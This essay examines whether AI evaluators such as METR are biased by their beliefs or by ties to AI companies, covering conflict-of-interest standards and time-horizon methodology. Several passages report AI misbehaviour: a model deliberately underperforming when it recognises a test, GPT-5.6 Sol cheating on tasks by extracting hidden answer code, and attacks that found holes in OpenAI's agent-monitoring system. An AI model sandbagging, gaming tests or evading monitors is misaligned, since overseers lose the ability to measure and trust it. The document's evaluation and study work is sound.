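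In at least two cases METR's results contradicted its staff's expectations. Rein had been "extremely skeptical" that capability would follow a regular trend over time, and was surprised when it did. Progress had seemed to him to depend on haphazard decisions by individual companies and on which of them Nvidia's chief executive happened to like. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team didn't expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR estimated a speed-up of roughly two times.

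The evaluators found more than they expected, which is moderate evidence against the accusation that their expectations determined their findings. However, this evidence relies partly on Mowshowitz's description of what other people thought, and someone who has long expected AI progress to accelerate eventually may be quick to accept that it has happened early.

### Why METR tests software and AI research

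The choice of tasks is the best place to look for the belief's influence. METR's RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) is a set of difficult machine-learning research tasks. In one, the test-taker receives a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words) have been scrambled in an unknown way, and has to repair them. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do this kind of task reasonably well. For the time-horizon study, METR combined RE-Bench with a broader collection of tasks in programming, data analysis, machine learning and cybersecurity, and with 66 tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds.

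Rein confirmed that METR chose tasks like these partly because it feared that AI would automate AI research. The threats that most concern METR depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. He also gave two other reasons. A program can check whether code works, but it is hard to write one that checks whether a short story is any good. AI developers also concentrate on these skills, so testing them is a good way to see what current training methods can achieve. An evaluator who did not believe in recursive self-improvement would still have these last two reasons to start with software.

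Many people outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities also worry about recursive self-improvement. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI, the EU's AI Act and the leading AI companies all highlight it as a key concern. OpenAI's safety framework warned of it as early as 2023. Officials may have picked up some of this concern from the safety community, so their agreement may not be entirely independent. But the companies have announced that they are trying to automate their own research, so it makes sense to measure their progress, whether one finds the prospect frightening or exciting.

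The belief may have had more influence on when METR wants to test models. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that the usual practice of testing a model just before its public release is badly timed, because by then the company has already built the model, its staff may be using it, and thieves could steal it. She wanted evaluators to assess the risk before a big training run begins. She also suggested that delaying a release for tests could do harm, because outsiders would be less able to find out how capable the companies' models had become. An evaluator who worries that a model will help build its successor has to look inside the company before release, while one who worried mainly about harm to customers would have little reason to.

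### When correct answers give a skewed picture

The main objection to METR's selection is that AI systems are worse at work that developers haven't concentrated on, so results from software overstate their general ability. Rein called this "basically a legitimate concern". METR has compared several fields and found that the differences can be large. At the time of the interview, the best models had a time horizon of about two hours on METR's main tasks. For ordinary computer use, such as clicking through a website or a desktop program, Rein recalled a horizon of only a couple of minutes, although it was growing at a similar rate.

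Suppose software tasks make up a tenth of all two-hour office tasks, and a model completes half of those but only one in twenty of the rest. Its success rate across all two-hour office tasks is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%. Someone who hears that the model can do half of two-hour software tasks, but misses the word "software", will overestimate its success rate about fivefold, even though the evaluator made no mistake.

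Readers of the 2025 study made errors of this kind. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that many people misread the study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. The study offered little evidence about that and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. In January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia went further, extending the trend to 2037, when they thought AI agents should be able to do work that takes human experts a century.

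Thomas Kwa, one of the study's two leaders, has warned against such projections. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most human tasks that last for months require collaboration. METR also hasn't clearly defined which tasks its collection is supposed to represent, so extending it in another reasonable way could produce quite a different trend.

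METR might share the blame for the misreadings. Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* criticises the whole idea behind the measure, but praises the care that went into the tasks and describes the technical paper as mostly responsibly written. It also says that METR's blog and tweets dropped the paper's qualifications and claimed far more than the study could support. If that is right, the problem arose in the publicity and not in the measurement, and a wish to warn the public could easily have influenced what METR emphasised there.

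On the other hand, people have to look for a hazard to find it. A town worried about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, puts its detectors in cellars. The readings will be higher than in the average room, so it would be misleading to present them as typical of the town's homes. But if the town had tested attics instead, it might have missed the danger. Similarly, a random sample of human work would contain hardly any AI research, so a model could become excellent at AI research without much change in its average score.

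Scores on AI research are therefore the right evidence for judging how close self-improvement is, but they are a poor way to predict how many nurses a hospital will need. The choice of what to measure becomes misleading when evaluators, or the people who quote them, use the scores to draw conclusions about something the tests don't cover.

METR has also asked questions whose answers could have undermined its own worries. Its experiment with software developers could have shown that AI was already speeding up their work considerably, but METR found that AI slowed them down and published that result.

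### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If an independent team can rerun METR's tests and get the same scores, METR's hopes matter little. But outsiders can rerun only the tasks METR has published, and it keeps most of its tasks private so that companies can't train their models on them.

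Motives matter when readers have to take the evaluator's word for something. METR estimated that about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from the company's use of its own AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate, and that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. It is reasonable to ask what the people making such a judgement believed beforehand.

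Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. An impartial evaluator raises the alarm about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If this evaluator raises the alarm, your estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If the evaluator is instead inclined to see danger, and raises the alarm about 95% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, its alarm should raise your estimate only to about 32%. If an evaluator always raises the alarm, your estimate should stay at 20%.

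A suspicious motive can make a warning worthless, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety. The Blaze came close to treating warnings that way when it called fears about AI "manufactured concerns". Even if METR's belief made all of its warnings worthless, the danger would be as likely as it was before METR said anything. If the alarm-prone evaluator in the example declared the model safe, your estimate of the danger should fall to about 2%, slightly lower than if the impartial evaluator had said so.

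Barnes has described how an evaluator's beliefs can fill a gap in the evidence. A model might recognise one of METR's tests, work out that a high score on dangerous abilities would cause trouble, and deliberately underperform. Its score would then look just like a weak model's. "You're basically just going on your prior", she said. She meant the reassuring prior that the model probably wasn't pretending, so an evaluator's beliefs can also make a result seem more reassuring than it should.

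Sceptics should face the same scrutiny. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is science fiction also has a prior belief, and might explain away a real acceleration. An evaluation team made up only of sceptics would have the same problem in reverse, and would exclude anyone who started out doubtful but changed their mind because of the evidence.

### The objection from inside the community

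People who believe in recursive self-improvement don't necessarily want to measure it. Some who share METR's fears think its most famous chart does harm. One participant in the community's online discussions found the chart's metric, the time horizon, very helpful for forecasting. But the participant said it was close to the last thing AI companies should try to maximise, because a model scores well by working independently for a long time on tasks relevant to self-improvement.

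Another critic had built one of METR's tasks and later became less proud of the work. They compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to treat Moore's law as a schedule, and each invested enough to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same. The critic fears that the time horizon could affect AI similarly, and that it has been more useful to investors such as Sequoia than to the public. The critic thinks tests of how easily people can monitor a model would be better, since companies that tried to score well on them would make their models safer.

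The METR researcher who wanted to tell the public what companies believe argued that if the chart were a major influence on the companies, they would be asking METR how to make their models more autonomous, and leaked plans would mention targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher had seen neither. METR had also decided not to publish a leaderboard or colour the models on its chart by company, to avoid encouraging a race. An employee of an AI company agreed that companies had their own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark, to care about long tasks.

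This argument is fairly convincing for the companies, since they can run similar tests themselves and already wanted to automate their research. It is less convincing for investors, who have no such tests and could well have put more money into AI because of METR's chart.

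## Are the evaluators too close to the AI companies, and do the independence rules catch it?

Other critics think METR and its peers soften what they publish because they depend on the AI companies' goodwill. METR has admitted that its working relationships influenced parts of one major report, although it stands by the conclusions. Evaluators' self-written rules cover salaries and shares fairly well, recent jobs and friendships less well, and a company's power to stop cooperating hardly at all.

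### The accusation

Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR can't restrain Anthropic, because its influence there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. In an essay addressed to the rationalist community, a campaigner against extinction risk from AI goes further and calls outside evaluation harmful. The campaigner argues that a warning matters only if somebody has to act on it, and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or restricted. The campaigner also thinks that evaluation wrongly places the burden of proof on outsiders, since companies carry on until one of them shows that a particular system is dangerous. In the campaigner's view, the evaluators behave like subordinates who depend on access to the models and improve the companies' public image in return.

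Anyone who had read only Bass's post would be surprised by another complaint in the essay, that evaluators consistently avoid mentioning extinction.

Several members of the community disagreed. They pointed to AI laws in the European Union, New York and California, and one credited evaluators with helping to get such laws passed. Legislators can more easily require outside tests if competent testers already exist. Expertise is also scarce, so people will inevitably move between the companies and the bodies that examine them, as they do between Wall Street and its regulators. One commenter wanted the campaigner to criticise particular decisions instead of inferring bad behaviour from personal ties. The campaigner replied that such ties are still evidence and are harder to fake than conduct.

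Only part of this argument concerns accuracy. A finding may be correct but useless if no law obliges a company to act on it. To support the accusation of leniency, critics have to show that closeness to the companies leads evaluators to publish milder findings than the evidence warrants.

### How closeness could soften a finding

Friendship is the most obvious way that closeness to AI companies could bias evaluators, since writing something harsh about a company may embarrass people they like. But the people evaluators know at these companies are mostly safety staff, who often want outsiders to be blunt.

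In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If Balesni and Korbak are right, contact with evaluators gave staff a way to get criticism out, and management punished it. Even if they are wrong, evaluators who rely on frank conversations with employees will probably have fewer of them once employees believe the story.

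Someone who used to work for a company may also be biased for or against it, depending on whether they feel loyal or left in anger. Barnes had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She left in 2022 partly because she wanted a neutral outside body to develop evaluations, and partly because she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. We therefore can't infer much from her years at OpenAI about whether she would go easy on it. A job that an evaluator hopes to get is more worrying than one they have left, because it clearly gives them a reason to favour the company.

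Free use of the models is the only thing of large value that METR openly accepts from the AI companies. The companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and tests that run a model repeatedly for hours use a great many tokens. Protos implies that accepting free tokens is hard to reconcile with METR's refusal of company funding. Medical journals would expect an author to declare free drugs or equipment from a manufacturer, so METR is right to declare the tokens. But METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and with $71 million in new commitments it could afford to buy a good deal of ordinary model use.

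No amount of money would get METR access to an unreleased model if the company refused. A METR employee has written that METR is held back more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by any shortage of staff or expertise. This partly answers Gyges's complaint that METR has too few people, but it concedes the more serious complaint that METR depends on the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and companies that no uniform set of rules corrects.

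A company can also get lenient reports without any evaluator biasing a result. Suppose four honest evaluators put the chance that a model will cause a serious incident at 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. Their average is 5%. If the company invites back only the two with the lowest figures, the average in the next round will be 3%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A conflict-of-interest form wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the evaluators has a conflict to declare.

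### What METR admits

The best evidence of leniency comes from METR's own account of its methods in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise.

METR let any company leave the pilot without public disclosure until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that a number of interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

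METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. Examples include the silent exit and METR's fairly high bar for challenging a redaction.

METR also left out some unflattering claims because, it says, they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. One reader took this to mean that METR had dropped the claims to preserve its relationships. That isn't quite what METR wrote, though the reading is natural because the admission comes in the middle of a paragraph about those relationships. Cutting weak and irrelevant claims is ordinary editing, but it creates a bias if flattering claims of the same quality stay in. The admission would be more informative if METR also said how many flattering claims it cut for the same reasons.

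METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Such comparisons would be the simplest way to check Bass's claim that METR protects Anthropic. METR's tact probably benefits all four companies about equally, but it makes the claim harder to refute.

None of this shows whether any conclusion changed, or by how much. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR had more freedom this time than under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit its reports for approval. It also openly listed the limits that remained, which an organisation whose main aim was to please the companies would have had little reason to do.

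METR has also published unwelcome findings about a company that gave it access. METR's *Updates* records that in October 2026 one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities. This is only weak evidence against the accusation, because a company can fix a list of security holes and even take credit for having asked for it. Evaluators would face a harder test if their findings gave a company a reason to delay a profitable model.

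### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement gives METR better terms than the pilot did. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a three-level system. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is at the top level.

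Anthropic can demand narrow redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This fixes much of the problem with the pilot's unmarked redactions. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

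Headlines about "independent evaluators" can easily obscure the difference between the levels. If Anthropic can withhold a report produced at the lowest level, the reports the public sees may be the more flattering ones, however honest SecureBio is.

Six evaluators may also miss a lot even if they don't mean to be lenient. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. Large banks get rotating teams of examiners who can draw on decades of experience. Krell expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. He still prefers the arrangement to none, and wants to see whether Anthropic lets in more evaluators as its models become more capable.

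OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 divided the evaluation work among four organisations. This reduces the risk that one friendly or overworked team misses something. It also raises a new question about ownership, because one of them, Goodfire, had taken money from Anthropic.

### METR's own test

METR's conflict-of-interest policy is based on a thought experiment, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff should list every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed, and then consider whether publishing all of this would give a reasonable person outside METR "materially less trust in the assessment".

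The test covers any potential conflict of interest, including close friendships as well as shareholdings. The result also depends on what each person did. Readers probably wouldn't object if a researcher whose brother works at Anthropic formatted the graphs in a report about the company, but they might if that researcher wrote the conclusion.

Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine how someone unlike themselves would react. People who spend their days among AI researchers may well think it normal to have friends at Anthropic and assume that a reasonable outsider would agree. They have less excuse for that assumption after the reaction of September 2026.

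The US Securities and Exchange Commission applies a similar test to financial auditors. It asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. But the SEC can overrule the auditor's own answer, and it also lists ties that automatically disqualify an auditor. METR could copy the list without waiting for a regulator.

### AEF-1 and its alleged loopholes

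Transluce's *Governance* dates the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025 and says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all used the standard. The evaluators have therefore written the rules they use to certify their own independence, as many professions did before governments intervened.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes. He finds it odd that the standard runs to about 19 pages but barely engages with the large literature on conflicts of interest, when the medical journals' shared policy takes about one page. He gives an example using the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy. Andy leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister Ann, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father, who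 also invested in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

In the parts of AEF-1 that he quotes, section 2.2 prohibits the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. An evaluator with a serious conflict can therefore satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it.

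**Recent and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman is right that this wording misses someone who left last month or has an offer waiting. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. He gives three examples:

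- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.
- METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment in its November 2026 report on Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

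However, the general duty in section 2.4 is broader than the checklist question. A pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator who did not disclose one would break the standard even after answering every specific question truthfully. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure. The checklist therefore has a real loophole, which the general duty narrows. It still needs closing, because a careless evaluator will answer only the questions on the form.

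A 48-month rule would catch many of the people who understand how the most advanced models are trained, because they learned it at one of the companies within the past four years. The rule would do little harm if it required only disclosure, but it could leave evaluators short of expertise if it barred them from taking part.

**Competitors.** Section 2.2 covers only control by the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator assessing Anthropic without breaking this clause. His real-world example is Goodfire, which studies how models work internally and uses the results to design AI systems. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 wouldn't stop the evaluation.

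Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example is also weak support for the accusation of leniency, since a company partly owned by Anthropic would have more reason to be harsh on OpenAI than lenient. American heart specialists have a sensible rule for the same problem. Members of their guideline panels who have ties to a competing manufacturer can discuss the relevant recommendations but can't vote on them. Goodfire could likewise test OpenAI's models and leave the overall verdict to the other evaluators.

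**Relatives and friends.** AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant, which is why the shares in the Raggedy Andy story go to a sister. American audit rules count siblings as close family, and an auditor loses independence if a sibling has an accounting or financial oversight role at the client. AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar definition. Friendship is much harder to write into a rule, because nobody can say exactly when a colleague becomes a friend. A sensible evaluator would disclose shared homes and romantic relationships, but not ordinary acquaintances.

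Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of being invited back. He is right, but a better disclosure form wouldn't fix this. Every evaluator that depends on voluntary access has this interest, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers decide which of them to trust. Only changing who controls access could remove the interest.

Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His examples show incomplete disclosures and gaps in the rules, but none shows that an evaluator changed a finding.

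### The letter on embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. More than a hundred signatories set out what the companies would have to accept before the public could believe the results.

The letter's ownership rule is stricter than section 2.2 of AEF-1. The signatories want no embedded evaluator to be owned or governed by "frontier AI companies", meaning any of the companies that build the most advanced models. This includes competitors, so the rule would exclude an evaluator of Anthropic that OpenAI controlled. Goodfire's position depends on whether a minority investment counts as ownership. Embedded evaluators should also have no other significant business with these companies and should accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find. Free tokens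 meet this last condition as long as the company supplies them whatever the evaluator finds.

The letter addresses several weaknesses of the Frontier Risk Report. It recommends that companies let evaluators speak directly to company boards and publish their evidence. Any redactions should be temporary and made only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. They should also have protection against lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

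The AI Evaluator Forum can't protect evaluators against everything, though. A company can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement without suing or punishing anyone. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to the redaction and access terms requested in the letter, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could offer worse ones next year.

### Auditors and nuclear inspectors

Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from nuclear safety, where government inspectors work permanently at the plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to give these inspectors free office space and access equivalent to that of regular employees. METR's position inside Anthropic looks much the same, except in who appoints the evaluators and who can remove them.

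| | Who chooses the examiner? | Who pays? | Can the company end the examination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies offices, equipment and model use | Yes, since it is voluntary |
| Auditor of a US listed company | The company, through a committee of its board | The company | It can change auditors but must have one |
| Resident nuclear inspector | The government regulator | The regulator, largely from fees it charges the industry | No |

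Whether the company pays its evaluator matters less than one might expect. Listed companies pay their auditors directly, and METR's refusal of company money is stricter than anything in financial auditing. But a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements between them. Such a rule would prohibit the silent exit that METR offered in its pilot. AI companies and evaluators could easily copy this rule by agreeing in advance to announce when an evaluation ends early and to let both sides explain why.

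Auditing also shows how badly self-regulation can fail. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and both firms collapsed after Enron's accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also barred an audit firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief had worked on that company's audit at the firm during the previous year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that AI assessors could lose their independence in similar ways, through contracts, shares and later jobs. The plan takes Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜV, as a model and urges governments to create trusted institutions before a disaster.

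The nuclear regulator worries about inspectors' friendships as well as their financial ties. Inspectors who spend years at one plant get to know its staff, so the regulator normally moves them after seven years at most. METR could also rotate its six employees at Anthropic, but it would need more people with the right skills, and each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

American policy on AI is still far from either model. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which, NPR reports, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, and CNBC found that basic questions were still open, including who would fund the evaluators, how much they could see and who they would report to.

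The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, describes a draft rule that would extend this to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that run the model, and every level of access a company gives its own employees. An evaluator working for the Commission on these terms would have no reason to fear losing access over a harsh report, but it would still depend on the Commission, which has political interests of its own.

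### Could any rule cover a shared belief?

None of the rules described so far was designed to address what evaluators believe. AEF-1's checklist asks about facts that can be looked up, such as a job or a shareholding. Anthropic's criteria concern shares and dependence on the company. METR's test starts from potential conflicts among its staff, and an opinion about recursive self-improvement isn't normally a conflict. An evaluator could comply with all of these rules and still employ only people who expect an intelligence explosion next year.

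The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose policy Bak-Coleman recommends as a model, offers a partial precedent. It recognises that intellectual beliefs can create a conflict of interest, as can personal relationships and academic rivalry. It asks authors to disclose such conflicts but doesn't forbid them to have opinions. Under a similar rule, AI evaluators might have to state what they expect a major assessment to find before they see any results. Readers could then check whether the evaluators had found only what they expected.

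But disclosing a belief doesn't reduce its influence, just as naming a donor doesn't reduce the donor's influence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make the point about donors in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, which criticises the United Nations' new expert panel. They add that independence also concerns the evidence a body relies on. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including an estimate of how quickly time horizons are doubling. Even a panel whose members had no ties to anyone could adopt an assumption from the evidence it used.

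Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for presenting a smooth consensus when forty experts from different fields must have disagreed. The nearest thing to a rule against this is in the forum's letter, whose signatories want companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. People with opposed expectations can agree on procedure, since the signatories include both Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is known for doubting forecasts of very rapid progress.

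The letter's wording is loose enough that a company could choose a biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist from the same circle of friends and claim to have included different viewpoints. A stricter rule would require at least one evaluator on each major assessment who had publicly predicted a different result. It would also have to make the company publish all the conclusions together. Otherwise, a company with estimates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% could quote only the 2%.

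## At which steps could a shared belief change a measured result?

People make choices at every step of measuring METR's time horizon, so an expectation of fast AI progress could influence the result at any of them. It could do so most easily where outsiders can't repeat the work, such as in METR's estimates of how long people need for the longest tasks and in the effort it puts into getting a good performance out of each model. But the choices METR has documented don't all push the result upwards, and in the most extreme case its usual rule produced the lowest of three possible figures.

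METR times people on a set of tasks and runs models on the same tasks. It also has to choose the tasks, score the runs, fit a curve relating a model's success to task length, and draw a trend line through successive models.

### Choosing the tasks

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. One of the easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script (a file of computer commands), which takes a person three seconds. A much harder one, which takes eight hours, is to make a program that tests financial trades run about thirty times faster.

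When choosing tasks, researchers who expected rapid progress might favour the kinds of work that the newest models had just become good at. They might also be quicker to call a task faulty when a strong model failed it. Either habit would raise new models' scores more than old ones'. METR guarded against this for its 66 shortest tasks by having people write them before seeing how any model performed.

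According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR revised the collection in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily exploit a loophole. Progress then looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131, because the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

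A belief in acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would an innocent change in the mix of easy and hard tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It says it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the trend is "somewhat sensitive" to the choice. A written selection rule, fixed before anyone ran the models, would remove most of the doubt.

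### Timing the people

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks, and its own staff did the shortest ones. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. In the original study, researchers estimated how long 21 tasks would take because they had no such times for them.

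These estimates matter most for the newest models, because only long tasks are still hard for them. The old collection had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, six of them with measured human times. The revised collection has 31, but METR has measured human times for only five. METR itself pointed out this weakness. Researchers who expected models to have reached a certain horizon could easily and sincerely overestimate the human times for the other 26.

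METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that about 80% of the researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could plausibly take two hours or thirty-two. Even when the length comes from a single measured attempt, the 80% range is a factor of three.

METR's own documents differ on which way this distorts the results. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the listed times for long tasks were too short, because METR counts only successful attempts and so leaves out people who would have needed much longer. This would make models look weaker than they are. The 2026 analysis argues instead that the longest times in noisy data are usually overestimates, which makes the best models look too strong. Its author's tentative correction would reduce their horizons by about 30%, though the reduction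 could be anywhere from zero to 60%. When the author treated every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight, recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%.

### Running the models

METR runs each model about eight times on each task. The model works through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, can make a very large difference to the score.

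An evaluator who expected fast progress might keep improving the scaffold when a new model fell below the trend line, and stop once the model reached it. In the original study, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the others the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. Both were recent models, so the extra work may have made the trend slightly steeper. METR developed its scaffolds on separate tasks, which made it harder to tune them to the test.

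METR also describes its effort as limited and its results as a reasonable lower bound. An evaluator determined to find alarming abilities would probably have spent more. Over 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what METR would have paid a person for the same work, so METR could have given the models many more attempts or much more reasoning time.

For the 2026 revision, METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared the two on the same tasks. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The old software did not consistently favour newer models, which it might have done if METR had built it to confirm a trend.

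### Scoring the runs

METR counts each run as a success or a failure. On tasks that allow partial credit, a run succeeds only if the model reaches a score that represents human performance. If METR had averaged the partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had a horizon of nearly two hours, about twice the published figure. METR rejected this method because it is easier for a model to get half marks on most tasks than to match a person half the time.

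METR (2026) faced a much bigger choice in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with such runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
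|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule depends on a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success measures whether the model can get the result by any means, which matters for some dangers but is weak evidence of its skill as an engineer. Discarding the runs isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

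METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An organisation that wanted to frighten people could have led with 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, but METR said this was far beyond what its tasks could reliably measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A standard rule limits an evaluator's freedom to pick a convenient answer but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as cheating, and any cheating METR misses counts as success.

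METR still had to judge how capable Sol was. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Here an expectation did help decide the conclusion, and made it more reassuring. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also reviewed the text, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

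### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that the probability *p* of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula is the same as *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half for any β. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1, it should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

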